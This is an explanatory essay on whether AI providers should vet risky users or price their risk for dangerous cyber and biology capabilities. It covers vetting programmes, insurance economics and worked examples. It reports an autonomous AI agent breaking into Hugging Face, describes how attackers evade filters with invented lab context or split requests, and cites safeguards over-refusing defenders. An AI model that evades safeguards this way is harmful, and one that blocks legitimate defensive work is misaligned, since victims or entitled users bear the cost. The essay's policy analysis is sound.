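# Excluding risky users versus pricing their risk in access to dangerous AI capabilities

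## Two ways to deal with a risky user

Some AI models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and some can help with hazardous biology. Companies that sell access to these models must decide how to handle customers who might use them to hurt people. A company can refuse the customers it judges risky, or it can let them in at a price that reflects the harm they may do, through a surcharge, a deposit, legal liability or compulsory insurance.

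The decision often starts from an ordinary request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code" and who may want to patch the program or break into it. A defender and an attacker may even submit the same code, since the attacker can paste in a program that somebody else wrote.

Safeguards have already blocked defenders. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff tried to use commercial models to analyse the attack log, which contained more than 17,000 events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. The safeguards could not tell someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff finished the analysis on their own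 machines with an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run).

People in the field call such abilities "dual use". Anthropic, another large AI developer, cites dual use in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) as the reason its general models block most security work. It offers looser limits to professionals who pass a check.

### What the terms mean

A *dangerous capability* is something a model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm, such as building a working cyberattack. Repeating what a search engine returns in ten seconds adds too little to count.

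*Misuse* is harm that a user causes on purpose with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that the user acts against the developer's intent. The plan treats mistakes, where a system does harm without knowing it, as a separate problem. Some developers' safety frameworks make a similar split for cyber risk, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If a careless engineer's AI agent wipes a database, checking the engineer's intentions would not have prevented the harm.

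Under *gated access*, users must pass a check before they can use a capability, and the provider refuses those who fail. The refusal often covers only the dangerous capabilities. Applicants rejected by Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for instance, can still use the general models and can apply again after seven days.

Gates usually work together with a *safety classifier*, a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes a scheme in which such a filter blocks dual-use requests from most users but allows them from authorised security researchers. A provider needs the gate to check who is asking, because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" may not show on its own whether it is safe to answer.

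Under *priced access*, a user can gain access by paying a charge or posting a deposit, which the provider sets according to the expected harm. Under *insured access*, the user, a firm that builds on the model, or the model's developer must carry insurance against misuse losses, so an insurer sets the price of the risk. The effect of that price depends on which of them must carry the insurance.

### Three parties who can pay for the risk

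The main advantage of charging users is that the charge falls on the person who decides whether to do harm. A deposit works similarly, since the user gets it back after a period of good conduct and loses it otherwise. But to vary the charge by user, the provider needs some estimate of each user's risk, which takes mostly the same information as deciding whom to exclude. Without that information, the provider can only charge everyone the same.

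A deployer is a firm that builds products on a developer's model, such as a security company whose scanning tool runs on the model. It sees its customers more closely than the developer does, so a charge on the deployer gives it a reason to choose them carefully and monitor what they do. Gates also apply to deployers. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service or product that a member firm offers to its customers, and it does not yet accept applications for products in which those customers can prompt the model directly.

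*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes pricing at this level. Firms that sell the work of AI agents would charge for each use of the model, plus a liability premium that rises with the difficulty of checking the task. They would post collateral or buy insurance to make their promise to cover losses credible. Because the premium depends on how hard the task is to check, it is better suited to an agent's errors than to deliberate attacks. An attacker's task may be very easy to check, such as stealing a file, and would then carry a low premium.

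For the developer, a price on risk means liability after a disaster or an insurance premium before one. Users don't see this price directly, but it affects whether the company releases a capability, how widely, and with what safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers may struggle to price an individual AI company's technological risk, and that they then lose a tool for encouraging care. It argues that even a crude price can affect how much of the risky activity a company takes on. If that is right, a crude premium would push a developer to sell less access to dangerous capabilities overall, but would give it little guidance about which applicants to turn away.

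"Price the risk" could mean quite different policies, such as a surcharge on a hobbyist or a premium on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer that pays a large premium can recover it by raising its prices a little for everybody, in which case harmless users pay most of it.

### What today's prices measure

AI companies already charge for access, but their prices mostly don't reflect the risk a user poses. Developers sell model use by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of a word, and token prices depend on running costs and demand.

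The clearest evidence is a pair of Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5, released to a restricted group, and Claude Fable 5, released to the public. The two are identical, except that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's answers) and gives weaker help with building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both. The next versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, also had equal prices in Anthropic's rate card of August 31, *Claude Model Pricing* (2026). Mythos customers paid no surcharge for the dangerous capabilities. It is fair to reply that they had already passed a check and so were less risky on average, but in that case Anthropic was managing the risk through the check rather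 than the price.

AI prices vary for reasons other than the user's risk. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists half-price tokens for work that can wait, a 10% supplement for processing inside the United States, double rates for faster answers on some models, and negotiated discounts for large customers, but no charge for the risk that a user poses. Scarcity also affects prices. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, connected OpenAI's new tiers with a shortage of computing power. In August 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek began to charge twice as much at peak hours on weekdays (paddo, 2026, *The Token Price Became a Timetable*). An attacker who works at weekends therefore pays half the rate that a defender pays at a weekday peak hour.

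Subscription prices are even less tied to harm. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) describe subscriptions as heavily subsidised to win customers.

Token prices have fallen as models have become more dangerous. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026, which its cost analysis attributes to better software and model design. The public model Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* warns that the model is capable enough to be misused for wide-reaching cyberattacks or for building bioweapons, and gives this as the reason for its safeguards. A price on risk would therefore have to be a new charge on top of the token price.

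### Some ideas from insurance

Insurers have dealt with risky customers for centuries, and much of the argument about priced access borrows their vocabulary.

In *underwriting*, an insurer judges a risk and decides whether to accept it and on what terms. A car insurer looks at a driver's age and past crashes, quotes most drivers a price and turns a few away. Insurers can also write a *policy exclusion*, a clause that leaves a kind of loss uncovered, such as damage during a street race. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) lists risk-based prices, underwriting standards and policy exclusions as ways insurance could help govern AI.

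*Adverse selection* is the tendency of the riskiest people to stay in a market when the seller charges everyone the same price, because they know more about their own risk than the seller does. If a health insurer offers everyone the same premium, healthy people find it poor value and leave. The remaining customers are sicker on average, so the insurer must raise the premium, and more healthy people leave.

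*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A driver whose insurance fully covers theft has less reason to lock the car. In *third-party moral hazard*, insurance changes the behaviour of outsiders. For example, kidnappers may prefer a victim whose employer has ransom insurance.

Someone is *judgment-proof* when they cannot pay for the harm they cause, so the prospect of paying does not deter them. An uninsured driver with no savings who cripples a pedestrian may owe millions that they will never pay. Compulsory car insurance partly solves this by making drivers pay something in advance and giving the victim an insurer that can pay the claim.

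The last idea is *correlated loss*, which is loss that strikes many policyholders at once, so an insurer cannot spread it. One driver's crash doesn't make another driver's more likely, but a hailstorm damages cars all over town on the same afternoon.

Car insurance is an imperfect model for misuse, because most crashes are accidents. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six tests of whether a private insurer can cover a risk. Two of them require that the loss happens by chance and that nobody causes it on purpose. A policy covering an attacker's own misuse would fail both. Insurance against misuse makes more sense when the policyholder is not the wrongdoer, such as a developer, a deployer, or an honest user whose account is stolen.

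### A pool of 100,000 applicants

Invented numbers make it easier to compare the regimes. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a dangerous capability. Twenty of them intend serious harm, and each of the twenty, if admitted, has a 5% chance of causing a loss of $500 million. These figures are illustrative and nobody should read them as estimates. The expected harm from admitting everyone is

20 × 0.05 × $500 million = $500 million,

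which comes to $5,000 per applicant.

No applicant in the pool poses the average risk. The 99,980 honest applicants add nothing to the expected harm, and each of the other twenty adds $25 million. A provider who knew which applicants were which could refuse the twenty or charge each of them $25 million. The two policies would have nearly the same result, since hardly anyone could pay. A well-funded criminal group or a government might be able to, and then only refusal would keep it out. The main disagreement between excluding risky users and pricing their risk is about what to do when the provider cannot tell who they are.

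One option is to charge all applicants the average. At $50 per million output tokens, $5,000 buys 100 million tokens, or around 75 million words. A bank's security team might not notice a $5,000 charge, but it would probably keep a student who hunts bugs in the evenings from getting access.

The three parties also face very different versions of the same risk. A deployer with 1,000 customers drawn at random from the pool has a $5 million share of the expected harm. But each of the twenty has only a 1% chance of being among its customers, so there is an 82% chance (0.99 to the twentieth power) that it serves none of them. The developer's expected loss is the whole $500 million. If the twenty act independently, it has a 36% chance of no loss, a 38% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more, which means at least $1 billion. So even a fund that collected $5,000 from every applicant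 would run short about a quarter of the time. If several attackers exploited the same newly found flaw, the losses would be correlated and the shortfall could be much larger.

The pool is simplified. It has twenty malicious applicants whatever access costs, and it leaves out both the benefits of honest use and thieves who take over other people's accounts instead of applying.

### Yardsticks

The obvious measure of any regime is the harm it prevents. In the pool, keeping out a malicious applicant reduces the expected loss by $25 million, provided that person does not get the same help elsewhere. This is a serious condition, because attackers can switch to an open-weight model when commercial ones block them, as Hugging Face's staff did.

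This has to be weighed against *legitimate use lost*, the number of honest applicants, out of 99,980, whom a regime refuses, prices out or delays. This count understates the loss if some of them would have fixed flaws that an attacker later exploits, because the regime has then caused some of the kind of harm it exists to prevent.

*Cost* in the full sense means resources used up, so not every payment counts. If a provider collects $5,000 from each applicant and pays it out to victims, the charge moves wealth from one group to another. The wages of the people who check documents, an insurer's overheads and the hours that applicants spend gathering proof are all costs.

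Finally, *behaviour under stress* matters. A regime may perform well in a quiet month and badly when thieves are selling stolen accounts, when a major attack is under way, or when one insurer faces several large losses at once. High demand alone can also strain a gate. Anthropic aims to decide applications for the middle tier of its cyber programme within two weeks, but says reviews are taking longer because so many people have applied.

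## The case for refusing risky users

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decided that some of their models were too good at hacking to sell to everyone who could pay, and began vetting customers for them. Defenders of this choice argue that a provider learns more from who a customer is than from what they ask, and that having to pay will not stop a person who intends serious harm.

### How a gate works

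A gate starts with limits on all users, including those who never apply for access. The developer trains the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as asking for help to steal passwords, and runs safety classifiers to flag suspicious activity. Some flagged requests get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic, for example, passes many of the cyber and biology questions that its classifiers flag in Fable 5.2 to less capable models.

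The developer chooses how strict these limits are. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one cyber test, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Stricter limits also block more defenders. Anthropic loosened its limits with Fable 5.1, allowing users to ask the model to find flaws in software but not to write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that programmers using its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards.

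Users whose work the limits still block can apply for looser ones, and the provider then checks who they are. An individual applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-time cost of commercial identity services at under $2 per user. Checking all 100,000 applicants in the invented pool would therefore cost less than $200,000, while each malicious applicant adds $25 million to the expected harm. Identity checks leave a trail for investigators, which may scare some people off, but they tell the provider little about what an applicant plans to do.

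For that reason the provider also asks about the applicant's work, and asks for more as the capabilities become more dangerous. By late 2026 Anthropic had three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
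| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, after a review with the US government | 25 |

A firm that tests other companies' security can qualify for the middle tier with a single proof in its own name, such as a recent credit in the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Most of the accepted proofs take months or years to acquire, so a criminal can't produce them quickly.

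Approved accounts are worth stealing, as a breach of Mythos access showed, so approval comes with security rules. Red Team applicants must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant login methods. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will no longer accept API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model.

The provider keeps monitoring users after granting them access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets 30 days as the default retention period for customer data, although some customers with an existing exemption may have none retained. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access. OpenAI likewise blocks credential theft and attacks on third parties' systems, including for its verified defenders. Monitoring gives the provider another chance to catch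 someone it should have refused. It also means the company holds records linking named people to sensitive questions, which Wybitul counts among the approach's drawbacks.

### The programmes of 2026

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. In April OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added tiers. The highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. That model could also examine a compiled program for flaws without the source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

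OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained its next specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, mainly to be more permissive, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT-5.5. Approval therefore mostly gave users fewer refusals when they tried to use abilities the model already had.

By late 2026 the programme was part of a product line called Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on some models. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, which loosens the limits on the newest general models and opens some specialised ones. The most advanced specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI also tells customers that a "commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access", so payment does not replace the check.

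Anthropic started with a much smaller group of users. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser and a 27-year-old flaw in the security-focused system OpenBSD. Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access went to eleven named partners, among them Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to subsidise these first users of its most dangerous model.

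Early results support the claim that vetted defenders put such a model to good use. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) reported that the company's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations. That figure counts only flaws found, though, and finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix.

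Anthropic introduced the split between Mythos and Fable in the same month, and gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. The arrangement has lasted through the later versions, apart from an interruption that began in June. Glasswing partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, the same as Fable 5.2. A vetted customer therefore pays 68% less for a stronger model, but still has to pass the check. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the strictest tier.

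Google followed in September 2026 with its Fairwind Program, which had more than 650 partners at launch. Four Flynn, a Google vice president for security, announced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms would come first. Members may give access only to their own security staff.

Similar access checks exist for biology, and they rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models. Applicants must show their affiliation, their authority to apply and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. A separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, has a Discovery tier for everyday tasks such as reviewing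 literature and a Research tier for frontier work. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes access routes for organisations and for laboratories at US universities, but none for a person working alone. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1.

### Why the check falls on the person

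Wybitul makes the argument for vetting people most clearly, using the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. A filter that checks only the wording will either refuse the researcher or help the attacker, as it would with a request to find flaws in code.

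Some filters are meant to infer a request's purpose from the rest of the conversation. But an attacker can invent a laboratory, a supervisor and a deadline in a few sentences. Attackers can also break a harmful request into ordinary questions that a filter would let through. Wybitul concludes that making filters harder to trick does not resolve the dilemma. Even a filter that always classified the content of a request correctly could not identify who sent it. Removing the knowledge from the model does not help either, because the vaccine researcher then loses it too. A certificate from a biosafety authority is much harder to fake than a description of a laboratory.

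His proposed system refuses to provide ambiguous material by default. Experts sort the material into categories and set a check for each, perhaps an identity check for laboratory protocols of moderate risk and a government biosafety certificate for the riskiest knowledge. A classifier examines the model's answer as the model writes it. If the answer falls into a category the user has not unlocked, the system can refuse or, when the classifier is unsure, log the exchange for review.

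The strength of the case depends on what the provider did before. If it asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, no honest user loses anything and some gain access. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement, provided that the checks deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. That condition matters because attackers who pass the checks gain access to capabilities that the provider used to refuse to everyone. A section below covers the evidence on how often this happens.

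The trade-off is harder when the provider asks for verification on material it used to give out freely, since honest users then lose time. Wybitul estimates that this loss is small for pathogen biology. Even a crude system that required verification for every pathogen-related query would affect about 0.85% of queries, and one existing set of safety classifiers already refuses around 0.5% of queries by mistake. The loss would probably be larger in cybersecurity, because people use these models so much for programming. Wybitul presents the framework as a high-level proposal and did not build it. The companies' cyber programmes now apply much of it, but with ordinary classifiers instead of the new detection method he suggests.

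In their research plan for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues propose restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses, alongside safety training and monitoring. They favor this partly because it reduces what an attacker can try to reach. Far fewer people can try to trick a model that requires vetting than one open to the public.

Advocates of *differential access*, the strategy of shaping who gets strong cyber capabilities to give defenders an advantage, focus more on the users who are let in. They worry that if a provider refuses everyone, attackers can still use open-weight models, steal a better one or, if they work for a government, build their own, while defenders with nothing comparable fall further behind. On this view, a provider should release modest capabilities widely, vet users for riskier ones, and reserve the most dangerous for a few mature defenders, and only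 such restrictions make it reasonable to release a model such as Mythos. The advantage is temporary, however. Flynn describes early access as an "adaptation window" in which defenders can secure their systems before attackers exploit new capabilities, so it helps only those who patch in time.

### Attackers who cannot pay

None of this shows that a provider should refuse risky applicants outright, because it could instead verify people and charge more to those who look dangerous, or let them in and make them pay for any harm they cause. The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of when making people pay for harm fails.

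*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability, which makes people pay for harm after it happens, with safety rules set beforehand. Liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than the regulator does, and it saves effort because courts act only when harm has occurred. Rules work better when people could not pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit.

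Shavell developed the point about payment in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a person spends x on care, and an accident that causes a loss L then happens with probability p(x). The socially best level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Someone who must pay for all harm and owns more than L will choose that level. But a person whose assets y are smaller than L can lose only y, so they minimise x + p(x)y instead. The smaller y is compared with L, the less care they take and the more willing they are to take up the dangerous activity. Shavell also found that such people have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have had to pay.

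The malicious applicants in the hypothetical pool are an extreme case. If one of them owns $50,000 and has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, their expected payment is at most $2,500, against $25 million of expected harm. If the victims can identify the attacker only one time in ten, that maximum falls to $250. Shavell was writing about accidents, where the person responsible gains nothing from the harm itself. An extortionist profits from the harm, so an expected payment of $250 would be trivial next to the ransom.

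Requiring a deposit partly solves the problem of users who cannot pay for the harm they cause, because the money is collected in advance. But a deposit large enough to cover the expected harm would exclude nearly everyone, and a competent criminal would treat one that ordinary applicants could afford, say $5,000, as a business expense. Prison deters people who have no money, but only if they can be found, which identity checks make easier.

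Two of Shavell's considerations count against screening applicants. Applicants know more about their own intentions than any reviewer does, and a provider has to check every honest applicant to find the few who are dangerous. His argument against relying on payment is also much weaker for wealthy organisations. OpenAI makes customers in its biology programme cover third parties' claims if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms. A pharmaceutical company can pay those claims, while a lone attacker could sign the agreement with no intention of paying.

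### A limit or a price

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gave economists a general way to analyse whether a regulator should fix the amount of something or put a price on it. People often cite its result in favour of hard limits on dangerous activities.

Weitzman imagined a planner who wants firms to produce some good, such as clean air. The planner can order a fixed quantity, or offer a price and let the firms decide how much to produce. The firms know their costs and the planner can only estimate them. If the planner's best estimate is right, the two methods give the same result. If it is wrong, then with a fixed quantity the firms produce the planned amount at the wrong cost. With a price they adjust to their real costs, but the quantity drifts away from the plan. Weitzman's formula shows which error does more damage:

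Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here Δ is the expected advantage of the price over the fixed quantity, so a negative Δ means the fixed quantity is better. C″ is the rate at which the cost of one more unit rises as the firms produce more, and it is positive. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is usually negative because each further unit helps less than the one before. σ² is the variance of the planner's error about the cost of an extra unit. It affects the size of Δ but not its sign, which depends on whether C″ is larger than −B″.

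In the AI case, the good is dangerous access withheld, its benefit is the harm avoided, and its cost is the legitimate use lost. If marginal harm rises steeply as access widens, B″ is strongly negative. A price set slightly too low then lets in enough extra access to do a great deal of damage, so a fixed limit is safer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each further user values access $1 less than the one before, so C″ is 1. The provider misjudges what users will pay by $2,000, with equal chances of guessing too high or too low, so σ² is 4 million. If it sets a charge, 2,000 more or fewer people than planned will buy access. If each further user adds $3 more expected harm than the one before, B″ is −3 and Δ is 4 million × (−3 + 1)/2, or −$4 million. A cap on users then beats the charge by $4 million on average. If the harm from each further user rises by only 20 cents, the charge beats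 the cap by $1.6 million on average.

The argument for refusing risky users requires harm that accelerates, not just very large harm. There are reasons to expect some acceleration in cybersecurity. The number of people who can patch software and restore systems is limited, so ten serious attacks in one week may do far more than ten times the damage of one. Harm may also accelerate with the level of capability, for example when a model that could only spot flaws becomes able to chain several into a working attack.

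Harm does not accelerate this way in the pool of 100,000 applicants, because the malicious ones act separately and each adds the same expected harm. If the provider cannot tell them from the others, each person admitted adds the same expected harm, so B″ is zero and the formula favours the price. An engineered pandemic could weaken Weitzman's argument further, since the first release might do most of the damage and a second would add less.

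If the harm from a single malicious user would exceed the combined benefit to all unvetted honest users, a provider should allow no unvetted access at any price, whatever the slope of the harm curve. Weitzman's formula doesn't settle this case because it compares small errors around a sensible middle amount. For the worst capabilities, such as pandemic weapons, the simpler comparison of total harm and benefit probably supports refusal better than Weitzman's argument does.

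His model also assumes that the planner can enforce the limit, so that the quantity ordered is the quantity produced. A gate can't guarantee this, because people steal accounts, resell access and switch to open-weight models or less careful providers. If access leaks, the quantity varies under a limit too, and the limit loses the advantage it has in the formula.

Supporters of gates tend to overlook another mismatch with Weitzman's model. In the model, one tonne of smoke is like another, and the planner cares about the total. A gate sorts people and may not limit how many are admitted. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 users per organisation come closest to the model's limits, while Defense Access has no default cap and would admit everyone who qualified. Weitzman's result therefore supports capping numbers more than vetting people. The case for vetting rests on the differences between people,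 and on Shavell's point that the most dangerous of them don't respond to prices as Weitzman's firms do.

### Whom the gates let in

Whoever controls access also gains considerable power over other companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, in an industry where competitive advantage used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure. Glasswing's launch partners include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which does not ease this concern.

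Access can also depend on an applicant's nationality and customers. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only US organisations could use it, though the company was working with the government to widen access. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's legal environment could force it to hand over access, and is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An excellent security team could be turned down on these grounds through no fault of its own.

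OpenAI has answered the objection most directly. It doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises clear, objective criteria, such as identity verification, which it will automate over time, so that legitimate defenders "large and small" can get access. The promise had some substance in April, when the programme covered thousands of individuals while only about 40 organisations had Mythos Preview, by the count in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals and aims to decide those applications in two days. It has also suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run large projects of this kind, which would give the companies less say over who gets access.

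The reply is convincing for the lower tiers and much less so at the top. For Daybreak, OpenAI weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", among other factors. An identity check can't verify that ability, and the factor plainly favours large firms. This preference may be justified, because a flaw fixed in a major operating system protects everyone who uses it, which is also why Google put large platforms near the front of its queue. But then the access policy favours size on purpose, and objective criteria don't answer people who object to that.

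Charging for risk would also be biased, in favour of people with money. A student who hunts bugs in the evenings could not afford a flat charge of $5,000, but can get Anthropic's Defense Access with a paid subscription, a photo ID and a description of the work. If the same student wants to write exploits, paying more will not help. The student would have to either join an approved organisation or register a company, recruit enough certified testers and wait a year.

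## The case for pricing the risk

A developer that vets its users decides how strict the vetting will be, but strangers bear most of the harm when it lets the wrong person in. A hospital loses its computers, or a bank's customers lose their savings, while the developer loses some reputation. Supporters of pricing want somebody who could have prevented the harm to pay for it. In the invented pool, a developer that had to pay for the harm would have reason to spend up to $25 million to keep out one malicious applicant. It might then vet applicants very strictly without being ordered to.

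Four instruments could put a price on the risk: a charge on use, a deposit, liability with compulsory insurance, and a catastrophe bond. They differ mainly in who pays and how much information about the user they require.

### A charge equal to the expected harm

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that an activity does to other people. If each tonne of smoke does $30 of damage and a factory pays a tax of $30 a tonne, the factory will cut its smoke wherever that costs less than $30 a tonne. With dangerous AI capabilities, the user would pay, and the provider or a government would set the rate. People whose work is worth less to them than the charge would do less of it or not use the capability at all.

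The rate is hard to set. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) survey possible AI taxes, from taxes on company profits to duties on particular activities. They discuss problems such as measuring the harm, activity moving to where the tax does not apply, and uncertainty about who ends up bearing the cost. They argue that each tax has to match a specific harm.

A tax on tokens would be the easiest to collect, because providers already count them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on model use at the point of sale, backed by audits, to offset the economic damage of automation, such as shrinking tax revenue. It suits that purpose because the damage plausibly grows with use, but it is a poor way to price misuse. If the 100,000 applicants in the pool each used 10 million output tokens, recovering $500 million would take a tax of $500 per million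 tokens, ten times what Anthropic charged for Mythos 5. An attacker who needed 2 million tokens would pay $1,000, while a bank that used 200 million to scan all of its software would pay $100,000. A charge on one activity, such as writing working exploits, would track the risk better, but penetration testers would pay most of it.

None of the AI companies' prices described earlier includes a charge for the risk a user poses. The businesses that charge for AI risk are insurers, which sell mainly to firms that build or use AI products.

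### Deposits

A deposit costs an honest user much less than a charge of the same size. If money earns 5% a year, a user who leaves $5,000 with a provider for a year gets the $5,000 back and loses only $250 of interest. The provider or a regulator sets the amount, and the threat of losing it should discourage any misuse that the provider can detect.

For a competent criminal, though, a $5,000 deposit is only a business expense, and its expected cost falls if the provider misses most misuse. If the provider catches one case in four, the attacker loses $1,250 on average, which may still deter someone who hopes to make $1,000. Deposits are also too small to compensate victims. If all twenty malicious applicants in the pool lost theirs, the provider would collect $100,000, while the expected harm is $500 million.

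Mistakes could easily cost more than that. A provider that wrongly confiscated the deposits of 1% of honest users would take about $5 million from roughly a thousand people, fifty times what it took from the twenty. It would also profit from each mistake, which is a good reason for a third party to hold the deposits.

Economists have studied a similar rule that requires anyone who does something dangerous to own a minimum amount of assets. According to the review in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, such a rule may work better than compulsory insurance when people mainly control how likely an accident is, while insurance may work better when they mainly control how bad it is. Both results concern accidents, whereas a user who intends harm is trying to make that harm both likely and severe.

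### Liability and compulsory insurance

Any charge on users fails against criminals who have no money, as Shavell's work on the judgment-proof problem showed. Supporters of liability reply that the law should charge the developer, which trains the safeguards, controls access, can read the logs, and usually has far more money than the attacker. A court sets damages after the harm, or an insurer sets a premium in advance, and either should make the developer screen and monitor its users more carefully.

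The reply depends on developers being able to pay. AI policy researcher Cristian Trout tested this in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* by asking which developers could pay a legal judgment of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any company can buy commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Trout thought that smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would go bankrupt, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive by raising more money from investors. He used 2025 figures, so his doubts about the fastest-growing companies may be out of date.

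In the pool, where each successful attack costs $500 million, the reply works well because any of the four giants could pay for the damage from several attacks in a year. It fails for the worst capabilities. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion. No company could pay that much, so if a model helped somebody start a pandemic, its developer would be as judgment-proof as the attacker.

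The law also has to hold the developer responsible for what a criminal did, which it does not do automatically. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with that of its industry, so a developer whose safeguards were as weak as everyone else's might owe nothing. Trout therefore prefers no-fault liability for catastrophes, under which the developer pays even if it was careful. He also worries that under a negligence rule, insurers may find it cheaper to hire lawyers than to reduce harm. Cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings might have proved negligence.

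Courts normally award damages only for harm that has happened, and after a big enough catastrophe there may be nobody left who can pay. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has argued that courts should award extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been an enormous one. That way, the developer would pay for the risk while it still had the money. Weil also supports compulsory insurance. To set the extra damages, courts would have to estimate the size of disasters that never occurred, which is much harder than measuring a victim's actual losses.

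Insurance has to be compulsory for this purpose, for the reason Shavell gave. Each company then pays part of the cost of a catastrophe through its yearly premium.

### How an insurer builds a premium

To price a risk, an insurer starts with the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim multiplied by its average size. It then adds its expenses, such as the wages of people who inspect customers and handle claims, and a charge for capital. Claims run far above average in some years, so the insurer needs a reserve to pay them, and the investors who supply it want a return.

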